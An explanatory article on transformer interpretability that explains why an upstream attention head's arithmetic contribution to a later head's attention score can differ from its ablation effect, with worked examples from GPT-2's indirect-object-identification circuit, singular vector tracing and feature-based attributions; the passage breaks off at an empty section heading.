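# Why an attention head's contribution to a later attention score can differ from its causal effect

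## Residual stream, attention heads and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. Much of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. Researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of heads and other parts that carry out one recognisable task. To find a circuit, they need to know which earlier parts a given head depends on. They can calculate this from a single run of the model, or disable part of the model and run it again.

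A head's arithmetic contribution to a later attention score can differ from the effect of deleting that head. Suppose a head late in the network computes a score of 8 for a pair of tokens, and 6 of those 8 points come arithmetically from one head several layers earlier. A researcher deletes the early head, runs the model on the same sentence, and gets a score of 7, a drop of only 1 point. These numbers are invented, but similar gaps occur in real models, and both figures can be correct. Explaining the gap requires knowing how the parts of a transformer pass information along and what "deleting" a part involves.

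### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position in the text. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking the vector as input, and "writes" to it by adding back the result of its computation.

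Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also show that the heads within one layer work independently and that each adds its own output. The vector that a later head receives is therefore

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{o}_1 + \mathbf{o}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{o}_n$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding and each $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the output of one earlier attention head or one earlier MLP layer (the other main kind of layer, described below). "Component" is the general word for any item in this sum, the embedding included.

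Because $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum, a researcher can multiply each term separately by a later head's matrix and see how much each contributed to the result. The sum also lets a head in layer 9 read what layer 0 wrote without any layer in between passing it on. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do by writing the negative of what is there.

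### One attention head, step by step

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, set out the computation for this model. For one receiving position it runs as follows:

1. **Query.** The head multiplies the residual stream at the receiving position by a learned matrix. The result is a query, 64 numbers long.
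2. **Keys.** At the receiving position and every earlier one, the head multiplies the stream by a second matrix, which gives a 64-number key for each position.
3. **Scores.** The head takes the dot product of the query with each key. This number is the attention score for that pair of tokens, and it can be positive or negative. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, so no token can draw on text that follows it.
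4. **Softmax.** The head divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64), exponentiates them, and divides each by their total. The scores become attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1.
5. **Values.** A third matrix turns the stream at each position into a value vector, and the head averages the value vectors using the attention weights.
6. **Output.** A fourth matrix expands the average from 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds the result to the stream at the receiving position.

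The first four steps determine where information comes from, and the last two determine what the head copies. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. In one case that Franco and Crovella plot, head 8.6 computes a score of 28.1 for a pair of tokens, and the resulting weight is about 0.83. The weight also depends on the competing scores, so adding 5 to every score for the same receiving position changes none of the weights.

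Before a head or an MLP layer reads the stream, LayerNorm takes the vector at each position, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. An MLP layer passes each position's normalised vector separately through a hidden layer of neurons with a nonlinear function and adds the result to the stream at that position.

### Logits and logit contributions

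After the last layer, the model applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix. This produces one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often use a logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus that of another, because it determines the odds between the two. A logit difference of 2 means the first token is about seven times as probable as the second.

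The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can multiply one component's output by the unembedding matrix to get its share of a logit. This share is called the component's logit contribution, or direct logit attribution. Normalisation complicates the calculation slightly because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fix the divisor at its value in the actual run, so that the shares add up to the logit.

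### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else while the model runs. Three replacements are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest and crudest option, replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

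Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice, but they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

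Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The component really does produce the replacement vector, but a single replacement may be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and saw substantial variation from one to the next. The choice of ablation method can change a study's conclusions. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which switching methods reversed the ranking of techniques for finding circuits.

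Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, a more general technique in which a researcher saves activations from one run and inserts them into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, for example, the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test identifies parts of the model that handle the landmark rather than English grammar.

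Patching activations from an altered prompt into a normal run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while patching normal activations into a run on the altered prompt ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components is enough for the task, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A null result from noising is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused.

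### Direct effect and total effect

The disagreement in the opening example comes from asking two different causal questions. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing a component as the change in a target when everything after the component recomputes as usual. They define the direct effect as the change in the target when every other component keeps the value it had in the unmodified run. The target can be an output logit or, as here, a later head's attention score.

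Call the early head A, and add a head B in a layer between A and the later head. In the normal run B adds nothing to the later head's score. When A's output is missing, B adds 5. (LayerNorm is left out to keep the sums simple.)

| Run | From A | From B | From everything else | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | – |
| A set to zero, B held at its old value | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
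| A set to zero, B free to recompute | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The direct effect of removing A is a drop of 6, and the total effect is a drop of 1. The same two drops would occur if B normally cancelled 5 of A's 6 points, leaving a normal score of 3, and stopped once there was nothing to cancel. A researcher cannot tell from the two drops alone which of these happened.

The figure of 6 read off the unmodified run matches the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues show that a component's contribution to the logits likewise equals its direct effect under zero ablation, provided that the normalisation divisor stays fixed.

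Researchers sometimes use "direct" more loosely. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen target while freezing all the other heads. The MLP layers and LayerNorms along the way still recompute, so an influence that runs through an MLP layer counts as direct in their results but indirect under the definition above.

### The indirect object identification task

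Most of the relevant experiments test GPT-2 small on a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

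They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. With the heads outside this circuit mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The roles that matter most here are these:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and write a signal that lowers the name-movers' attention to "John" |
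| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name-movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little in a normal run, and take over much of the work when the name-movers are ablated |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads are the clearest case of one head shaping a later head's scores. Their output enters the name-movers' queries, and when Wang and colleagues patched that path for all four heads at once, the name-movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The remaining heads in the circuit, the previous-token and induction heads, give the model a second way to detect the repeated name. Wang and colleagues speculate that the model contains negative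 name-movers because they hedge its predictions, which would limit the penalty for a confident mistake.

The backup heads provide a measured example of the opening puzzle. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the name-movers as a group and then the backups as a group, letting later heads respond. The backups had the larger effect, 0.74 against 0.14 for the name-movers. When the researchers repeated the comparison with samples of later heads held at their normal values, the order reversed, with an effect of 1.16 for the name-movers and 0.60 for the backups. The first ranking is therefore misleading about which heads contribute most in a normal run.

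That study, from October 2026, is typical in returning to a circuit published in 2022. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published head groups as its reference circuit, and Seth and colleagues validate seven of their toolkit's thirteen circuit-finding algorithms only on GPT-2 and IOI. Researchers reuse this circuit because they need a known answer to check new methods against, and few other circuits have been scrutinized as much.

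The known answer has limits, though. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that GPT-2's circuit for the task depends heavily on the order in which the two names appear, so "the" IOI circuit is partly an average over several. The model is also small and old. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described it as orders of magnitude smaller than state-of-the-art models. When they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names.

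## How an upstream head's contribution to an attention score is computed

In the opening example, an early head contributed 6 of the 8 points in a later head's score. A researcher can calculate this contribution from the vectors of a single run and the later head's weights, because the score is linear in each of the two tokens' vectors.

### The score as a single product

Take a receiving token $i$ and a source token $j$, meaning a token that $i$ may attend to. The score is the dot product of a query computed from $\mathbf{x}_i$, the vector at the receiving token, and a key computed from $\mathbf{x}_j$, the vector at the source token. Elhage and colleagues noted that the head's scores can be written without mentioning queries or keys at all, because the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ only ever act together:

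$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top \mathbf{x}_j = \mathbf{x}_i^\top \Omega\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

The combined matrix $\Omega$ is 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small. Its rank is at most 64, because the query and key are each 64 numbers long, so most directions in the residual stream have no effect on the score. The score is bilinear, so if $\mathbf{x}_j$ stays the same, doubling $\mathbf{x}_i$ doubles the score, and if $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores they would produce separately.

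The formula needs small adjustments for real models. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query and key. Franco and Crovella absorb these constants by appending a 1 to each token's vector and an extra row and column to $\Omega$. Many models newer than GPT-2 also use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Franco and colleagues show that applying an equivalent transformation to the token vectors makes it possible to keep one $\Omega$ per head, instead of a different one for every distance between two tokens.

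### One term per component

The vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ is itself a sum of component outputs. Writing $\mathbf{o}_{c,i}$ for what component $c$ added at token $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \mathbf{o}_{c,i}^\top\, \Omega\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the score through the receiving token. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives both this split and the reverse, which breaks up the source token's vector and leaves the receiving token's whole. In both cases, the score is exactly the sum of these terms plus a leftover term for the biases, which don't come from any upstream component.

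Franco and Crovella fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction, scaling and shift into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes. They hold the standard deviation it divides by at its value from the actual run, as McGrath and colleagues did for logits, so the terms still sum to the real score.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. It reproduces the score of 8 from the opening example and leaves out LayerNorm and biases. Let

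$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega\,\mathbf{x}_j = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A component's contribution is then twice the first number it wrote plus three times the second.

| Component | Output at the receiving token | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0, 2) | 6 |
| Head C | (2, 0) | 4 |
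| Embedding | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Sum | (1, 2) | 8 |

Contributions can be negative, and the positive ones can add up to more than the whole score, as they do here. A head's contribution also depends on the source token. If the second number in $\mathbf{x}_j$ were 0, head A would contribute nothing, even though it would write the same vector. Because the contribution can differ for each source token, no single number measures how much a head matters to the later head.

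The 6 in the table means that head A's output supplied 6 of the 8 points, given the source vector and the divisor that occurred in this run. It doesn't show what head C, or any layer between A and the later head, would have written if A's output had been missing, because the model never ran in that condition. Chen and colleagues state the same limit for the attribution method they build from this split, which they say measures contribution under the computation the model actually performed.

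The calculation also assigns the contribution to the last component that wrote the information. If head A only copied something from another token, the calculation still assigns A all 6 points. Finding where the information came from requires repeating the analysis on A, which is the idea behind circuit tracing from a single run.

### Slicing the matrix

A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 heads upstream of it. Franco and Crovella found that most upstream heads write at least something into the subspaces a later head uses, so nearly all of them have a non-zero contribution. Repeating the analysis backwards from each one would soon cover the whole model. Franco and Crovella's method, singular vector tracing, tries to separate the part of each token's vector that drives the score from the part that has little net effect.

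The method starts with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For GPT-2 small it gives 64 pieces, which Franco and Crovella call orthogonal slices:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{v}_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, (\mathbf{u}_k^\top \mathbf{x}_i)(\mathbf{v}_k^\top \mathbf{x}_j)$$

Each slice pairs a direction $\mathbf{u}_k$ in the receiving token's vector with a direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ in the source token's vector. Its term is the singular value $\sigma_k$ multiplied by each vector's component along its direction. The matrix in the worked example has two slices, with singular values 4 and 1. Their terms are 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, which again add up to 8.

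When Franco and Crovella computed the 64 terms for real token pairs, they typically found a few large positive terms and many others of either sign. They classify the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a head had only seven slices, with terms −5, −2, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 20. The first five add up to −1, and including the 9 would make the total positive, so the signal consists of the 9 and the 20. These add up to 29, close to the full score of 28.

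Across 256 IOI prompts, the signal usually consisted of 20 or fewer slices, and often only two or three. The numbers were similarly small for excerpts of ordinary text, so the pattern is not limited to IOI sentences. The slices also fit what researchers already believed about particular heads. S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six of the same slices across prompts. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, as expected for a head that has to compare two tokens in every respect.

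There is some reason to expect this. Franco and Crovella prove that, among single-slice matrices of a given size, the one built from a particular pair of vectors gives that pair the highest score. If training rewards a head for attending to certain pairs, it may therefore shape the slices to match them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) adds empirical and analytical evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to line up with the features it uses, provided the model represents those features as directions.

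The rule for separating signal from noise is cruder than the decomposition, and Franco and Crovella say it may be too permissive. The rule also discards every negative term, including strongly negative ones, which they observed are important for determining when a head does not attend to a token.

### The contribution formula

With the signal slices chosen, the method scores each upstream head by how much it wrote along them. Let $S$ be the set of signal slices for the token pair, and let $\mathbf{o}_i$ and $\mathbf{o}_j$ be what the upstream head added at the receiving and the source token. The two contributions, which appear as equation 8 in the 2024 paper, are

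$$c_i = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; \mathbf{u}_k^\top \mathbf{o}_i, \qquad c_j = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; \mathbf{v}_k^\top \mathbf{o}_j$$

The square root divides each slice's strength equally between the two tokens. Franco and Crovella describe $c_i$ as an estimate of how much the upstream head has changed the later head's score by writing to the receiving token. They warn that treating this estimate as the actual size of the change "overlooks processing that may affect the signal in between" the two heads. They cite earlier findings that later layers can compensate for an ablation and remove features that previous layers added.

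There is a second gap between the formula and the score, and this one has nothing to do with the layers in between. Restricted to the signal slices, the upstream head's exact share through the receiving token would be

$$\sum_{k \in S} \left(\sqrt{\sigma_k}\; \mathbf{u}_k^\top \mathbf{o}_i\right)\left(\sqrt{\sigma_k}\; \mathbf{v}_k^\top \mathbf{x}_j\right)$$

Equation 8 keeps the first bracket and omits the second, which measures how strongly the source token matches each slice. The equation therefore gives only a proxy for the head's share of the score, and its values do not add up to the score.

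The omission can change which head ranks first. In the worked example, both slices count as signal because neither term is negative. Equation 8 gives head C a contribution of 2 × 2 = 4 and head A a contribution of 1 × 2 = 2, but the exact shares are 4 for C and 6 for A. Equation 8 ranks A below C because A wrote along the slice with the smaller singular value, and the formula does not account for the source token being unusually strong along that slice.

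If the signal is a single slice, the missing factor is the same for every upstream head and doesn't affect their ranking, so the proxy should work well for a head like 4.11. Name-mover 9.9 uses more slices, so the proxy could rank its upstream heads in the wrong order.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, by Franco and Crovella, used the score minus the average score of the competing tokens. In the 2026 version, Franco and colleagues instead multiply what the upstream component wrote along a slice by $\Omega$ and the full source vector. This restores the omitted factor, and the terms sum exactly to the score.

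### From contributions to a circuit

The 2024 method turns contributions into a circuit by working backwards from the name-movers:

1. Choose a head and a token pair. The head must place more than half of its attention weight on that one source token, which Franco and Crovella call "firing".
2. Find the signal slices for the pair and compute every upstream head's contribution through each of the two tokens.
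3. For each token, keep the smallest set of upstream heads whose contributions make up at least 70% of the total.
4. Check whether each of those heads was itself firing when it wrote to the token. If so, go back to step 2 with that head and its own token pair.

Suppose the trace starts with head 9.9 at the last token of the Mary and John sentence, attending to "Mary". If head 8.6 is one of the heads kept at the last token, and it attends to the second "John", the trace continues from 8.6 to heads that wrote to the last token or to the second "John". The trace does not continue from a head that attends to the first token of the prompt, since heads usually put their weight there when they contribute little. The trace does not include MLP layers.

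The 70% cut-off is a rule of thumb, and small changes to it can matter when contributions are close. In the worked example, head C has 4 of the 6 points that equation 8 assigns to heads, or 67%, so a 70% cut-off keeps both C and A. A 65% cut-off would drop A, even though A has the larger exact share.

To test whether filtering the slices was needed, Franco and Crovella computed contributions to the name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token twice, once with all 64 slices and once with only the signal slices. With all 64, many upstream heads had high scores, and the S-inhibition heads, which are known to influence the name-movers there, did not stand out. Filtering suppressed many of the heads in the middle layers. Head 8.6 then stood out for both name-movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible for 9.9. A full trace without filtering left out most of the heads in the published circuit and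 almost all contributions to source tokens, and its worst errors involved connections between early and late layers.

This comparison is weaker evidence against raw contributions than it looks, because the unfiltered heatmaps still used equation 8, which omits the source token's factor. When all 64 slices are included, that factor is negative for some of them, so omitting it can make a head appear to raise a score that it lowered. Some of the noise may therefore come from the formula. Chen and colleagues later ranked upstream heads with a method based on the exact split, without slicing. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among inputs to the name-movers' queries, although the ranking excluded layer 0.

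The filtered trace, starting from the three name-movers on 256 prompts, broadly agreed with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. When Franco and Crovella kept only the connections that occurred more than 170 times, 21 heads remained, 11 of which belong to the published circuit. Precision, the fraction of traced heads that are in the known circuit, was therefore 0.52. Recall, the fraction of known heads that the trace recovered, was 0.69, or 11 out of 16. Recall excludes the other ten heads in the 26-head circuit, the negative and backup name-movers, because a trace working backwards from the name-movers could not be expected to reach them. The 16 include the name-movers, which the researchers supplied as starting points, so both figures probably overstate the agreement slightly.

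The ten unfamiliar heads in the trace are harder to interpret. Some may be errors, but the published circuit does not list every head that takes part. In their larger trace, Franco and Crovella identify head 2.8 as a likely omission. It attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, and they report that interfering with its connections affects task performance.

### The same arithmetic with features

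Singular vector tracing shows that head 8.6 wrote something head 9.9 could use, but it doesn't identify what that was. Another group of methods expands the score in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to something recognisable, such as "this is the name of an aunt". Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term for the remainder.

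The feature methods break up both tokens' vectors at once, so each term in the score belongs to a pair. The worked example can show this too. Suppose the source vector (0.5, 3) is the sum of an embedding, (0.5, 1), and the output of a head D, (0, 2). The score of 8 then divides as follows:

| At the receiving token | With source embedding | With head D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
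| Head C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Embedding | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The one-sided contributions are the totals in the margins. Head A's total of 6 and head D's total of 4 both include the same 4 points, which exist only because A's output at one token matches D's output at the other. Adding the two totals would count those points twice.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, wrote the score as a double sum over feature pairs and applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small. One of their prompts contains "WebM" twice, and the model has to complete the second occurrence after "Web". An attention head in layer 5 attends from the second "Web" back to the first "M". The largest terms in its score paired a "Web" feature at the receiving token with a feature at the "M" that roughly means "the previous token was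 Web". This pairing explains why the head attends to that "M", which a list of upstream heads would not explain.

Anthropic researchers developed the idea further in 2025 under the name QK attributions. Their earlier maps of how features influence one another took the attention weights as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a map showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", with no indication of why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand both tokens' vectors into features, a bias and an error, and multiply everything out:

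$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; \mathbf{d}_a^\top \Omega\, \mathbf{d}_b \;+\; \text{terms involving a bias or an error}$$

Here $f_a$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the receiving token, $g_b$ is the activation of feature $b$ at the source token, and $\mathbf{d}_a$ and $\mathbf{d}_b$ are their directions. The terms sum to the score, and the researchers rank them by size. For "Aunt Sally", the heads that mattered seemed to combine attention to any name with attention to names of aunts and uncles specifically.

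In a longer prompt, the model had to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the receiving token matched "token after Mary" features at the source, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides separately matched each other. Cross-pairings, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. Looking at pairs of features shows these matches separately, whereas a one-sided contribution would have merged them into totals.

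A pair of features can also lower a score. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, pairing a "yellow" feature with "banana" features raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another. When the question said "red", the effects reversed. Kamath and colleagues call the two sets concordance and discordance heads, and found that changing the colour features feeding them could flip the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

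QK attributions differ slightly from head-level contributions. Kamath and colleagues train their autoencoders on the residual stream, so a term identifies what was in the stream but not which component put it there. Ge and colleagues train theirs on the outputs of individual layers, so a term can be traced to the layer that produced it. In both cases, the bias terms belong to no component, and they can be important. On a multiple-choice question, part of the attention to the right option came from the query-side bias interacting with a "correct answer" feature, which suggests that the heads involved tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context.

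Kamath and colleagues list several limits. Where the model normalises the stream before computing queries and keys, they replace that step with a linear approximation. In models with rotary embeddings, the score also depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream, so no feature there can account for its effect. The larger problem is that the terms explain a single score, while attention depends on how that score compares with the other tokens' scores. The researchers can also compute the terms for competing tokens, including negative terms, but they have to search by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter because they have no automatic way to identify them.

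## What the contribution leaves out

An upstream head's contribution leaves out how the outputs of later components would change if the head were deleted. The score is a product of two vectors, so a researcher can write out the missing terms exactly.

### Deriving the gap

Call the upstream head $u$ and consider what it wrote at the source token $j$, where the later head computes a key. Its contribution through that token is

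$$c_u = \mathbf{x}_i^\top \Omega\, \mathbf{o}_{u,j}$$

Now set $u$'s output at $j$ to zero and let the model continue, but hold the later head's query and LayerNorm's divisor at their original values. The source vector loses $\mathbf{o}_{u,j}$. It also changes by some $\Delta\mathbf{o}_{m,j}$ for every component $m$ between $u$ and the later head, because each of them may respond to the missing output. With the query fixed, the score is linear in the source vector, so it changes by

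$$\Delta s = \mathbf{x}_i^\top \Omega \Big(-\mathbf{o}_{u,j} + \sum_m \Delta\mathbf{o}_{m,j}\Big) = -c_u + \sum_m \Delta c_m$$

Here $\Delta c_m$ is component $m$'s contribution in the ablated run minus its contribution in the unmodified run. Anyone who treats $c_u$ as the effect of deleting $u$ assumes that these changes sum to zero.

The sum has more terms when the two heads are further apart. In GPT-2 small, only one MLP layer lies between a head in layer 8 and one in layer 9, but 96 attention heads and nine MLP layers lie between a head in layer 0 and one in layer 9. Later components also read the outputs of earlier ones, so a non-zero $\Delta c_m$ does not show that $m$ reads $u$'s output directly.

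The formula assumes zero ablation. With mean or resample ablation, the replacement vector also contributes to the score. If $u$ contributed 3.0 and the replacement contributes 0.4, the first term is −2.6 instead of −3.0.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the same calculation for logits. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and deleting it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The equivalent quantity for an attention score is $\sum_m \Delta c_m$.

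### When the query and the scale change too

An ordinary ablation doesn't hold the query fixed. The head $u$ may also have written at the receiving token $i$, and heads in between may carry the altered information there from $j$. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_j$ are the total changes in the two tokens' vectors, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \underbrace{\mathbf{x}_i^\top \Omega\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^\top \Omega\, \mathbf{x}_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^\top \Omega\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_j}_{\text{both together}}$$

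The key term is the expression derived above, and the query term has the same form with the tokens' roles swapped. The joint term appears only when both the query and key vectors change.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, head A contributed 6 points through the receiving token, and head D contributed 4 through the source token. Suppose that A and D are the same head working at two positions, and that no other component responds when it is deleted. Its two contributions add up to 10, but deleting it lowers the score by only 6, from 8 to 2. The difference is the joint term, +4, which both contributions include and their sum therefore counts twice.

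*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies terms like this in the model's output and calls them interaction effects. It proves that an interaction vanishes when everything downstream is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. An attention score is affine in the query and in the key separately, but not in both together, so it can contain an interaction even without softmax, LayerNorm or an MLP layer.

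The last correction is for LayerNorm's divisor, which depends on the whole vector and usually changes when $u$'s output disappears. Let $r$ be the product of the old divisors at the two tokens divided by the product of the new ones. Leaving out the bias terms, which LayerNorm does not rescale in the same way, the full change is

$$\Delta s_{\text{full}} = (r-1)\,s + r\,\Delta s$$

If the score is 8, $\Delta s$ is −3 and $r$ is 1.05, the score falls by 2.75 instead of 3. Rushing and Nanda derive the same expression for logits, but with one ratio instead of a product of two.

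### Backup and erasure

The two cases below return to the simpler setting, with a fixed query and divisor. In both, $u$ contributes 3.0 points, one other component responds when $u$ is ablated, and everything else contributes a constant 2.0 points.

| Contribution from | Backup, unmodified | Backup, $u$ ablated | Erasure, unmodified | Erasure, $u$ ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head $u$ | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
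| Responding component | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In the backup case, removing $u$ raises another head's contribution by 2.0, so the score falls by 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. In the erasure case, a later component normally cancels part of $u$'s contribution by adding −2.4 to the score. Removing $u$ also removes this response, so the component's contribution rises by 2.4 and the score falls by 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6.

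One formula covers both cases because it contains only changes. A rise from 0.5 to 2.5 and a rise from −2.4 to 0 both offset part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues make the same point with a toy model in which a later component adds its response to an earlier signal of 3. Deleting the signal has no total effect in either of two versions. In the first, the response is always the negative of the signal, so the output is 0 with or without the signal. In the second, the response is 0 when the signal is present and 3 when it is missing, so the output is 3 either way.

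The unmodified run looks different in the two cases, however. A researcher who lists all the contributions will see the eraser's −2.4 next to $u$'s 3.0. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a real head that works this way on logits. It lowers a token that earlier components have promoted and stops when they no longer promote it. But the list doesn't prove that the −2.4 is a response to $u$. A third component further upstream could produce both numbers, and then the −2.4 would remain after $u$ was removed and the score would fall by the full 3.0. Rushing and Nanda therefore reserve "erasure" for cases with a causal link. A trace that follows only positive contributions, like those in Franco and Crovella (2024), would miss the eraser.

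A backup is harder to detect from its contribution. The table shows the 0.5, but nothing about that value suggests a rise to 2.5. A backup that contributes nothing in the unmodified run does not appear in the list at all.

Some compensation that looks like backup may be closer to erasure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and they varied those neurons' signal in steps instead of simply deleting it. Over the normal range of the signal, a later unit's effect on the verdict was close to a straight line:

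$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the unmodified run and 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false. The slope $\gamma$ measures the unit's response to the signal, and "own" is the unit's effect without the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit counteracted the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensation comes from opposition already present in the unmodified run, which ablation removes, rather than from a response that starts after damage.

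Applying their line to the worked cases shows how similar the eraser and the backup are. The eraser has an own effect of 0 and a slope of −2.4. The backup has an own effect of 2.5 and a slope of −2.0, which gives 0.5 in the unmodified run and 2.5 without $u$. An own effect of 2.0 with a slope of −2.0 gives a silent backup, because the two parts cancel in the unmodified run. A single run gives only the sum of the two parts, so it can fail to reveal the opposition even if the opposition is always there.

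The evidence for a standing opposition comes mainly from one task, with a smaller test on IOI. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so finding a large majority of opposing units may not be typical.

### When later layers amplify the signal

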